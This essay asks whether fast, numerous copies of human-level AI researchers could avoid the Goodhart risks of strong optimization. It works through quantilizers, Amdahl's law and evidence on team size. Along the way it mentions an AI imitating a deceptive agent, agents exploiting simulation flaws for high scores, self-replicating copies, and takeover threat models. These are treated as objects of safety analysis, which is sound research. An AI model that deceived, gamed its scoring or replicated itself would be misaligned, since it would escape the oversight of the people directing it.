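# Speed and Parallel Copies of Human-Level Reasoning as an Alternative to Stronger Selection

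## The problem that speed and copies are meant to solve

Designers can get more out of an AI system by making it search harder, so that it weighs more possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. Alternatively, they can keep its reasoning about as good as a competent human researcher's, but run it much faster than a person thinks and run many copies at once. Some AI safety researchers have hoped that this second approach would bring most of the benefits of a superhuman AI with much less of the danger. They think the danger comes from searching hard for a high score, which tends to find actions that score well for the wrong reasons.

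### Goodhart's law, proxies and selection

Suppose a school district starts paying its teachers according to their students' test scores, which until then were a fair guide to how much the students had learned. Teachers now drill old exam papers and drop whatever the test leaves out, and a few change students' answers. Scores rise, even though students may not be learning more. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

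The test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. AI developers nearly always work with proxies, because nobody knows how to write down "good research" as a formula. Even a rough proxy can do little harm until somebody selects on it, which means generating candidates and keeping the ones that score best. The strength of selection is usually measured in bits. Keeping the best of 2 to the power k candidates is about k bits, so keeping the better of two is one bit and keeping the best of 1,024 is ten. The candidates come from a base distribution, which is the range of actions, with their probabilities, that a human-like source would produce without selection.

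*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with a small numerical example. A model answers a question with A 49 percent of the time, B 49 percent and C 2 percent. The true acceptability of these answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy used to score them is 60 percent acceptability and 40 percent some irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, on which A gets 0.2, B 0.3 and C 1.0. The proxy scores are therefore 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. The proxy looks reliable on the answers the model usually gives, because it correctly ranks A above B, but it gives the highest score to C, the worst answer. A system that always picks the highest-scoring answer lowers average acceptability from 0.743 to 0.4.

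*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, lists four forms of Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, the winning candidate owes part of its score to luck. In the causal form, someone acts on something that is only correlated with the goal, like a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the extremal form, a search reaches actions so unusual that the old link between score and goal no longer holds. In the adversarial form, an agent manipulates the score on purpose. These failures appear roughly in that order as selection gets stronger, so a developer who tests a system under weak selection and fixes what goes wrong may have seen only the mildest of them.

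### The quantilizer and its guarantee

If strong selection is the problem, one remedy is to select less. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, made this precise in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by their proxy score, takes the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q equal to 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what a human-like source might do. It imitates the source when q is 1 and approaches an ordinary maximizer as q shrinks towards zero. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI tasked with curing cancer. Lowering cancer rates by spreading some other fatal disease might score very well on a carelessly chosen proxy. Hardly any human would do it, so it has almost no weight in the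 base distribution and a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

A quantilizer limits expected harm because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. An action with base probability p gets probability p/q if it lies in the top fraction q, and zero otherwise. If harm is never negative, expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose the human-like source causes a disaster in one case in a thousand, and each disaster counts as a harm of 1, so the expected harm is 0.001. A quantilizer with q of 0.1 then has an expected harm of at most 0.01, which it reaches only if every disastrous action is in the top tenth. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing actions gets a better expected score under the same limit on harm.

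In terms of bits, a q of 0.1 is about 3.3 bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the ceiling on expected harm. The ceiling need not be where a system ends up, though. Here is what quantilizers of different strengths do with the three answers A, B and C from the example above:

| Fraction q | Bits of selection | How often C comes out | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
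| 1 (plain imitation) | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.700 |
| 0.02 | 5.6 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

A little selection helps a good deal because it discards the mediocre answer B, but more selection undoes the gain. The proxy score rises with every row of the table, so a developer who sees only that column can't tell where further selection starts to do harm. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, in general, nobody can locate this breaking point in advance. They add that a better-written objective would not remove the problem, since training on finite data with finite computing power always leaves some gap between the objective and what the model learned. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. The quantilizer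 is one candidate for such a limit.

MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that a quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In such games the factor of 1/q applies at every decision, so over ten decisions in a row with q of 0.1, a particular course of action can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was for the human-like source. The LessWrong forum's entry on *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that somebody could build.

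### Why more power brought more danger

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) considered what a quantilizer would look like in practice and was doubtful about the idea. The natural base distribution is a language model trained on human writing. One prompts it to continue the text of a good person who wants to accomplish some task, draws many continuations, and keeps a high-scoring one. With a single draw, the system is no more powerful than a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world and about as unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution.

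Drawing more samples makes rare successes reachable, but it also makes other rare outputs reachable. In Jermyn's illustration, the model at first plays a capable biologist of the kind that might exist today. Under stronger selection, it plays biologists more capable than any likely to exist, or the same biologist having the best insight of a lifetime. Eventually it may play a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Strong selection also takes a lot of computing power. Ten bits of selection take about a thousand samples and twenty bits take about a million, and a developer might do better to use that computing power on a larger model.

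One commenter replied that Jermyn had made the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not start from human behavior at all, not safer than the human-like model itself. That seems right, and the table above also shows that about one bit of selection can be pure gain. But the commenter concedes that quantilizers suit tasks that need little filtering, and transformative research needs a lot. If a human-like source would make a discovery once in a million attempts, reaching it dependably takes about twenty bits of selection. With a base harm of 0.001, the upper bound on the chance of disaster reaches 1 at ten bits, and beyond that the guarantee no longer limits the risk.

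### Leaving each thinker ordinary

The alternative is to keep q at 1, with no selection at all, and get power from speed and parallel copies instead. Human science suggests how this could work. No physicist of 1900 would have written down quantum mechanics in an afternoon, and a search for the single page most like a finished theory would first have turned up many pages that looked impressive but made no sense. A few dozen physicists produced the theory in about 25 years, through steps that were mostly unremarkable given the ones before. A result that is very improbable as a single leap can thus be an ordinary result of years of work. If an AI system reasons as a human researcher does, only much faster, it can go through those years in a short time. An instance, or copy, is one running process of a model, and many can run at once from the same trained weights, dividing the work as a field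 does. No individual step would then need to be one that a human would find strange.

Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives a formal argument for staying with plain imitation. Taylor's guarantee assumes that the effects a proxy omits can only make an action worse than its score suggests, and that the average loss over the base distribution is limited. Carey also allowed the omitted effects to be arbitrarily good, which Carey thought was a better model of a fully general, autonomous task. One action's enormous hidden benefits can then offset another's enormous hidden harms in the base average, so a quantilizer that happens to keep only the harmful action has no limit on its losses. Of the strategies Carey compares, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. Carey took some consolation from this and pointed to projects that would imitate human reasoning, such as brain emulation,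 but thought they had the disadvantage that they can basically produce superintelligence only in the sense of speed.

That phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes them:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a human does, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact in some way. It is especially good at tasks that divide into parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organizes them better.
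- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster. The comparison is with the difference between humans and other animals.

Fast copies of a human-like researcher would be both a speed superintelligence and a collective one, and the proposal is to stop short of quality superintelligence. Bostrom argues that the three forms differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is good at, but may have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the others. A large group of fast, ordinary AI researchers could design a mind better than any of its members. For some people, the whole purpose of the group is to design such a mind and work out how to make it safe before anyone builds it.

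### The plans that rely on it

OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend). The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its efforts and align superintelligence step by step. It gave the team four years and 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 and said the team would first train the automated researcher, then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence.

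OpenAI wrote "human-level", which describes how able a system is. The safety argument requires the system to be "human-like", meaning that it produces any given action about as often as a human researcher in the same position would. A system can easily be one without the other. For safety, OpenAI planned to train its automated researcher with the help of other AI systems, search for bad behavior and suspicious internals, and check the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them, rather than rely on human-likeness. Both the plan and the argument rest on the idea that multiplying human-level ability would be enough.

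Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team, which had lasted less than a year. OpenAI kept the aim of automating research and broadened it from alignment to AI research in general. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a target of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and the company announced on September 6, 2026 that it had one. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

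By OpenAI's own account in Fortune (2026), people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes OpenAI's system as a parallel layer around human researchers, who hand bounded pieces of work to several agents at a time. The problem that the Superalignment team had four years to solve remains open. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Says No Lab Has Solved Alignment* (Park, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in an essay the same week that no lab has solved alignment and called for voluntary slowdowns.

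Anthropic has a project closer to the 2023 plan. On April 14, 2026, it published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which the online magazine Fred Talks (2026) reprinted. The project uses language models to research scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that humans cannot easily check.

### The argument in three premises

None of these plans sets out its case for safety as a single argument from speed and numbers. A reconstruction that does so needs three premises:

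1. Enough fast copies of human-level researchers would produce transformative research, meaning results on the scale of decades of ordinary scientific progress.
2. Each instance can stay human-like while it does this work.
3. The collective, meaning all the instances together considered as one system, then applies no dangerously strong selection.

If all three premises hold, transformative research is possible without the strong selection that makes Goodhart's law dangerous. But each premise can fail while the other two hold. A million perfectly human-like instances might interfere with one another's work and discover little. The training that makes an instance a good researcher might also make it less like a human. And human-like instances can still apply strong selection together. If a manager has a million of them each propose a plan and keeps the plan with the highest proxy score, that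 choice applies about twenty bits of selection.

Responses to the argument fall into three camps. One holds that the approach works and is safer. The closest thing to a published defense of this view is *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), which considers AI systems that learn to imitate humans. Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell apart from a real human, and a good learning algorithm does not produce extremely poor imitations. They also answer six opposing arguments, most of which involve a subroutine that hijacks the imitator's behavior for its own ends. By contrast, they think that long-term planning agents, which developers train for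 the greatest possible competence, could cause extinction.

Their case is strong for one imitator in a human's ordinary position, but weaker for a group. No human has taken over the world, but no human has had a million copies or a thousandfold speed advantage either, so we have no historical evidence of what people would do with both. A faithful imitation would do whatever people would do in that position.

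The opposite worry is that human-like instances are too weak. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see no reason to believe that a model trained purely to imitate people would become more capable than they are. They prefer to have a model predict what humans would write under unusual conditions, which might produce better work than any in the training data. Even that work could not exceed what some conceivable human could do. This limit counts against the argument only if transformative research requires a mind better than any human's, since the proposal relies on speed and numbers to make up for the quality each instance lacks. However, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that adding more scientists now accomplishes roughly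 nothing. Another replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and questioned whether science cut back to its size in the 1700s would progress as fast as it does today.

Others expect the approach to be strong enough but no safer than the systems it would replace, even though each copy learned from humans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train a model on nearly everything people have written, so it imitates something far broader than any one person. Such a model can also use software tools, including high-speed search that no human can perform, and its copies can communicate faster than people speak or write. If it had a motive to replicate itself, the copying alone might take it beyond human capabilities.

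What kind of system a lab would copy also matters. Developers of leading language models first train a model to predict text, then train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well and penalizes drifting too far from the original predictor. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard when the original predictor is itself only a learned model of trusted behavior. Cohen and Hutter defend imitation elsewhere, but their defense covers systems that only imitate, and the models that labs now run as research agents have all had the further training.

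## What faster thinking buys

The first premise of the argument relies on both speed and numbers, which help with different kinds of work. A forum post, *How large of an army could you make with the first ‘human-level’*, compares two ways to use a billion seconds of human thought on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A billion people with one second each would fail, and probably could not even add two three-digit numbers. One person with a billion seconds, or about 31 years, could learn the mathematics first and should then find the problem easy.

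Work is parallel when people can do its parts at the same time, and serial when each step needs the result of the one before. More copies help with parallel work, but serial work depends on serial speed, which is how many times faster than a human one instance completes a chain of dependent thoughts. The post's author guesses that the first human-level AI will be at least 100 times faster, partly because Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, could write about a thousand times faster than a person types. This figure is rough because typing speed is a poor guide to thinking speed. Serial speed is also harder to increase than the number of copies. Processor clock speeds leveled off around 2005, and chipmakers have since added computing power mostly by putting more processors side by side.

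### Problems that cannot be split

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to define which problems extra processors can speed up. It treats a calculation as a network of simple logic gates. The network's width is the number of gates that work at the same time, and its depth is the longest chain in which each gate needs the output of the one before. A problem of size N counts as parallel if some network can solve it with width growing no faster than a fixed power of N and depth growing no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of N. With a million inputs, that might mean a depth of a few hundred steps instead of a million. Any other problem is inherently serial. Most computer scientists believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial, though nobody has proved it.

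In an easy Sudoku, several people could fill in different blanks at once, because the printed numbers determine each one. In a hard Sudoku, each blank depends on the others, so extra people help little. A more exact example is Rule 110, which starts from a row of black and white cells. Eight rules give the color of each cell in the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbors. A billion assistants could split up the cells of one row, but none could color a cell in the next row before the cells above it were ready. Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, so a general method for skipping rows would also be a shortcut for every kind of ordinary computation.

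Liu and colleagues mention that one can avoid working through a long chain of steps by guessing the whole chain many times and checking all the guesses at once. The number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the chain's length. If each of twenty steps has two equally plausible continuations, finding the right sequence takes about a million guesses and twenty bits of selection. That selection is harmless if the check is perfect, as it is for a formal proof, but if the check is only a proxy, it brings back the problem that the proposal was meant to avoid. A fast thinker can take the twenty steps in order and doesn't need this selection.

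Language models show a similar pattern. On four mathematics benchmarks that Liu and colleagues discuss, writing one long chain of reasoning worked better than writing many short chains and taking the most common answer, for the same total amount of text. None of this proves that scientific research is inherently serial. The theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and many practical cases have shortcuts or good enough approximations. But research resembles a hard Sudoku in that scientists usually choose their next question based on the last answer.

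### Amdahl's law

A faster thinker shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the general rule in 1967. If a share p of the original time goes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes a person 100 weeks, 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for results. At 100 times human speed, the thinking takes 0.9 weeks and the waiting still takes 10. The project finishes in 10.9 weeks, about 9 times faster, and the thinker is idle for more than nine-tenths of that time. Another tenfold increase in speed would save less than a week.

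| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a chip-design example close to the first row. If engineers spend 20 percent of their time producing candidate designs, a tool that does this 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235.

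The same paper warns that real workflows are not serial. A researcher can write up one result while the next experiment runs, or start several experiments together, so the longest chain of dependent waits sets the pace, not the sum of all the waits. But overlapping experiments that depend on each other can require many more of them. If a lab plans ten yes-or-no experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, running them all in a single round would mean preparing for every possible sequence of results, which takes 1,023 experiments instead of ten.

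### Can insight be accelerated?

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to research. It models a task as a series of decisions. AI agents handle the routine ones, a human has to supply the novel ones, and the novel share corresponds to 1 − p in Amdahl's formula. If 90 percent of scientific labor is routine and 10 percent is insight, science can go at most about ten times faster, however good the agents are. Liang thinks this explains why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress a century of biology into five to ten years rather than months.

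This ceiling depends on insight staying at human speed. Liang expects it to because each breakthrough requires an understanding of the last. That is a good reason to doubt that more copies would help, since the steps must happen in order, but each step could still take less time. Liang concedes this when discussing AI that improves itself, saying that a system that thinks 100 times faster than a human could fit a year of serial insight into a few days. If such a system does all the work, the 10 percent that is insight speeds up along with the rest, and the project goes 100 times faster instead of ten.

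Liang's examples of routine work, by contrast, include running assays and screening compounds, which take laboratory time no matter how fast anyone thinks. Liang says that the model leaves out physical delays and that they add to the limit it describes. For a fast thinker, the line between routine and insight is therefore in the wrong place, because insight speeds up while much of the routine work doesn't. At 100 times the speed, the 25 years in which physicists worked out quantum mechanics would shrink to three months if they had only needed to think, but they also had to wait for new measurements.

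Liang's ceiling fits present practice better than it fits the proposal. The people who direct OpenAI's automated research intern think at the usual speed.

### What a fast mind waits for

To a fast thinker, ordinary laboratory delays are very long. The table converts some of them into subjective time, the amount of thinking that fits into the wait. The laboratory figures come from McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, and the last row comes from Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

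| Wait | Calendar time | At 100 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria divide once | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 2 weeks |
| Human cells divide once | about a day | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| Cloning a piece of DNA | up to a week | up to 2 years | up to 19 years |
| Late-stage osteoporosis trial | 3 to 5 years | 300 to 500 years | 3,000 to 5,000 years |

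A separate problem is whether a mind would stay much like a human's through centuries of thought. Even if it did, it would need something useful to think about.

Some of these waits can shrink. McCarty points out that the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, so a lab that switched to it could save time on every step that involves growing cells. A fast thinker might find many more such shortcuts, which would raise the limit that Amdahl's law sets on the overall speedup. Other waits are part of what the experiment measures. A new osteoporosis drug has to prevent fractures, which are rare and unpredictable even in people at high risk, so trials follow 10,000 to 16,000 patients until enough fractures have occurred. Better candidates do not shorten these trials. They take as long as ever even though, as Teslo notes, rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well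 and about 84 percent of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 percent for drugs in general.

Teslo also describes delays that people cause. Qualifying bone density as a substitute measure for fractures took 12 years, mainly because the data was scattered across companies, funding was weak and the approval process was slow and opaque. According to Teslo's informal interviews, early trials start about twice as fast in Australia as in the United States. Most early trials in Australia need approval from an ethics committee but not from the regulator. Governments could remove some of these delays without new science, but researchers cannot remove them by thinking faster.

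Outside medicine, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of drought-resistant crops, which need one or more growing seasons in different climates, and particle colliders, which take years to build. A fast thinker would be tempted to use simulations instead. Tomašev and colleagues recommend simulations for filtering ideas but not for replacing experiments, because simulations are often crude and AI agents are particularly good at finding flaws in them that earn a high score. A collective that picks its best ideas by simulated results is therefore selecting on a proxy.

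AI research mostly has to wait for computing time. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a lab can replace one input with another. A value above 1 means thinking can largely replace computing power, and a value of 0 means extra thinking is useless without more computing power.

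Whitfill and Wu's first model gave an estimate of 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because raw computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments at the largest scale became more expensive as the models grew. We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, for example, that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing.

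There is better evidence that good judgment saves computing time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same score when running experiments one after another. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. But that gain comes from designing and interpreting experiments better, and the proposal keeps each instance at about a human level. A fast but ordinary researcher could probably recover some of the benefit by spending a subjective month planning each run.

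### Learning more from less data

The waits would matter less if a fast thinker could learn far more from each result. The best-known case for this is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, stars begin to flicker, one each second, spelling out a message in binary. After a month and a half, the flickers have formed a single picture of about four million bits, and the next picture comes ten years later. People study what they have while they wait. By the third picture, they understand much of the physics of the world it shows, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

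The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim beings who are running the human universe as a simulation. Humanity pretends to be stupid, talks its way onto the senders' internet and builds nanomachines in their world. This takes three of the senders' days, or half a billion years of human time. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

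However, the people in the story have an average IQ of 140, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. Later, nine cloned supergeniuses run the planet, and they add twenty more Einsteins when the work requires it. In the last line, the narrator credits humanity's success to being smarter as well as faster. Yudkowsky says our own civilization would think of the right hypotheses if it had ten years for each frame, but nothing in the story tests that claim separately.

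The speed is also extreme, since fitting half a billion years of thought into three days requires thinking about 60 billion times faster than the senders. A thinker at 100 times human speed would get ten subjective years between pictures only if the pictures arrived five weeks apart.

Even with these advantages, the people in the story still need new data. After years of work on the first picture, they are left with two rival theories, that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a kind of cellular automaton, like Rule 110. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, are strong evidence against the automaton theory.

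The physicist and blogger titotal, in *could a superintelligence deduce*, makes a similar point about the apple. Two apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each billions of times harder. A webcam cannot detect the attraction, and extra frames soon add almost no information. To measure gravity between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal accepts that an AI with the same information could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did, but not without the experiments. In a comment on the animated version of *That Alien Message* that Writer posted in 2024, titotal adds that the humans in the story have a whole universe in which to compute and run physical experiments, whereas an AI has only what people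 give it.

An ordinary mind with more time can therefore learn more from existing data and prepare better for the next experiment. The story gives little reason to think such a mind could skip the experiment.

### Which fields gain most

Speed alone helps most in fields where researchers spend nearly all their time thinking and can check answers easily. Mathematics and theoretical computer science fit this best, and Tomašev and colleagues expect them to accelerate first. Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, and software can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. Computing power still costs money, though. Tomašev and colleagues note that the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took a large deployment of agents running on the most advanced models, so the result depended on the number and quality of the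 agents as well as their speed.

Software gains the next most from faster thinking, because many tests finish in seconds or minutes. Experimental AI research has a lower limit on its gains if Whitfill and Wu's second model is right. Laboratory biology gains less, except where someone finds a faster method, and clinical medicine and crop science gain least.

Alignment research, which OpenAI wanted to automate, is spread across this range. Its theoretical side is mostly thought, so a fast researcher could do decades of it in months. But no automatic checker can tell whether a definition of "safe" captures what people mean by the word. If humans have to judge that, the researcher will produce arguments much faster than they can read them, and their reading speed will limit progress. Experiments on large models also have to wait for computing time.

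## What additional copies buy

A lab can also get more thinking done by running more copies, which is easier than making each copy faster. If research divided perfectly, 50 times as many researchers would do 50 times as much. In practice they do less, and economists often describe the shortfall with a parallelization exponent, a, where N times as many researchers do N^a times as much. The exponent is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the extra researchers add nothing.

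In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about AI companies with more or less staff and time, Greenblatt and Lifland assume an exponent of 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 people, and a deliberately severe 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post says 0.4 is about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and tentatively traces it to studies of software engineering. The table shows what these exponents imply.

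| Exponent | Output of twice as many researchers | Output of 50 times as many | Growth in staff needed for 10 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 3.2 times | about 2,150 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 4.8 times | 316 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 15.5 times | 27 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 50 times | 10 times |

If research output grows as the number of researchers to the power of 0.3, 4,000 people do nearly a third of what 200,000 would do. Nobody knows the right exponent for AI researchers, and estimates from human research may exaggerate how quickly returns diminish. A human field that grows quickly has to raise wages and hire less able people, so its spending rises faster than its useful work, whereas the ten-thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first.

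At very large numbers, though, the rule may overstate how much extra researchers add. Under the rule, with any exponent above 0, a big enough workforce could make any amount of progress in any length of time. The economist Phil Trammell doubts this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement, probably several times over. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can be useful at once, which rises as people find better ways to split up research and combine the results. A shortage of researchers was probably the tighter limit in the past, but the ceiling may matter more if automation multiplies researchers very quickly.

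### Why the extra researchers do less

Some of the loss comes from duplicated work. If two teams discover the same algorithm, they have produced only one algorithm. Suppose a field has 100 promising projects and each researcher picks one at random. The first 100 researchers cover about 63 of the projects, because many of them pick the same ones. A thousand researchers cover nearly all 100. Ten times as many researchers therefore cover only 1.6 times as many projects, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.2. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses the common name "stepping on toes" effect for diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel.

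A manager could have covered all 100 projects with the first 100 researchers by assigning one to each, but coordination takes time too. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 500 people form 124,750. Organizations avoid most of those conversations by splitting into departments, but then people don't know what other departments have found.

The remaining loss comes from serial work, which neither extra copies nor extra people can speed up. But copies should lose less to coordination than people do. Trammell notes that new instances can start with identical weights and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain when machines take over research from people. The copies would still have to agree on plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine them, and adding more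 copies would still stop helping beyond some number.

### Large teams and large fields

Human science offers some evidence on what happens as groups grow, though researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The 2019 *Nature* version covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). They scored each work between −1 and 1 for disruption. A work scores high if later works cite it without citing the sources it built on, and low if they cite both.

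As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. Solo authors were no more likely than teams of five to write a heavily cited paper, but their papers were 72 percent more likely to be among the most disruptive. Different kinds of scientists might prefer different team sizes, so Wu and colleagues also compared papers by the same author, and nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. If they are right, adding copies to a project would tend to make its results more conventional.

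Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, think that larger teams' papers score as less disruptive mostly because of how Wu and colleagues measured disruption. Larger teams cite more references, and the more references a paper has, the more likely a later paper that cites it is to cite one of them too. This lowers the original paper's score even if it was just as original as a paper with fewer references. Huang and Xie reproduced the pattern in a database of about 60 million publications, then randomly deleted references from the larger teams' papers until their reference lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Larger teams then came out as more disruptive, as they also did on a new measure that compares each paper with one of its references at a time. The new measure was better than the old one at identifying prizewinning work and other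 recognized breakthroughs.

The rebuttal is convincing for papers, and it also applies to the same-author comparison if scientists cite more references when they work in larger teams. It doesn't affect the results for patents and software. But even if larger teams are more disruptive, the exponent could still be low. In Huang and Xie's data, Nobel Prize-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, and comparable papers have 2.22. Larger teams may well be more likely to make a breakthrough, but a team with three times the members would have to make three times as many breakthroughs to match the smaller team's rate per member.

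A lab with a million copies would be more like a whole field than a team. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and found that ideas turn over more slowly when a field publishes more. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000. As electrical engineering grew from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the top 1 percent of its papers rose from 8.6 percent to 16.7 percent, and the share going to the bottom half fell from 43.7 percent to slightly above 20 percent.

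Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers who can't keep up rely on the papers they already know, and authors respond by tying their work to those papers. New ideas also arrive so fast that none holds attention long enough to spread. Two of the study's six predictions concern the disruption score that Huang and Xie criticize, but the figures above don't depend on it. Citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to progress. Chu and Evans also acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes.

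AI copies read much faster than people, but speed alone would not keep them from having more papers than they can read. If every copy runs 100 times faster, the copies also write papers 100 times faster, and each one still leaves the same share unread. A large group of copies would need some way to decide which results each member sees.

### Copies share their mistakes

The average guess of a crowd is often better than the guesses of most of its members, because people make different mistakes and these partly cancel out. Copies of a model have the same weights and learned from the same text, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. If N guesses have errors with correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent guesses:

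effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If the correlation r between guesses is 0, the N guesses count as N independent guesses, and if r is 1, they count as one. For values in between, the effective number approaches 1/r as N grows, so when r is 0.1, even a million copies are equivalent to only about ten independent thinkers.

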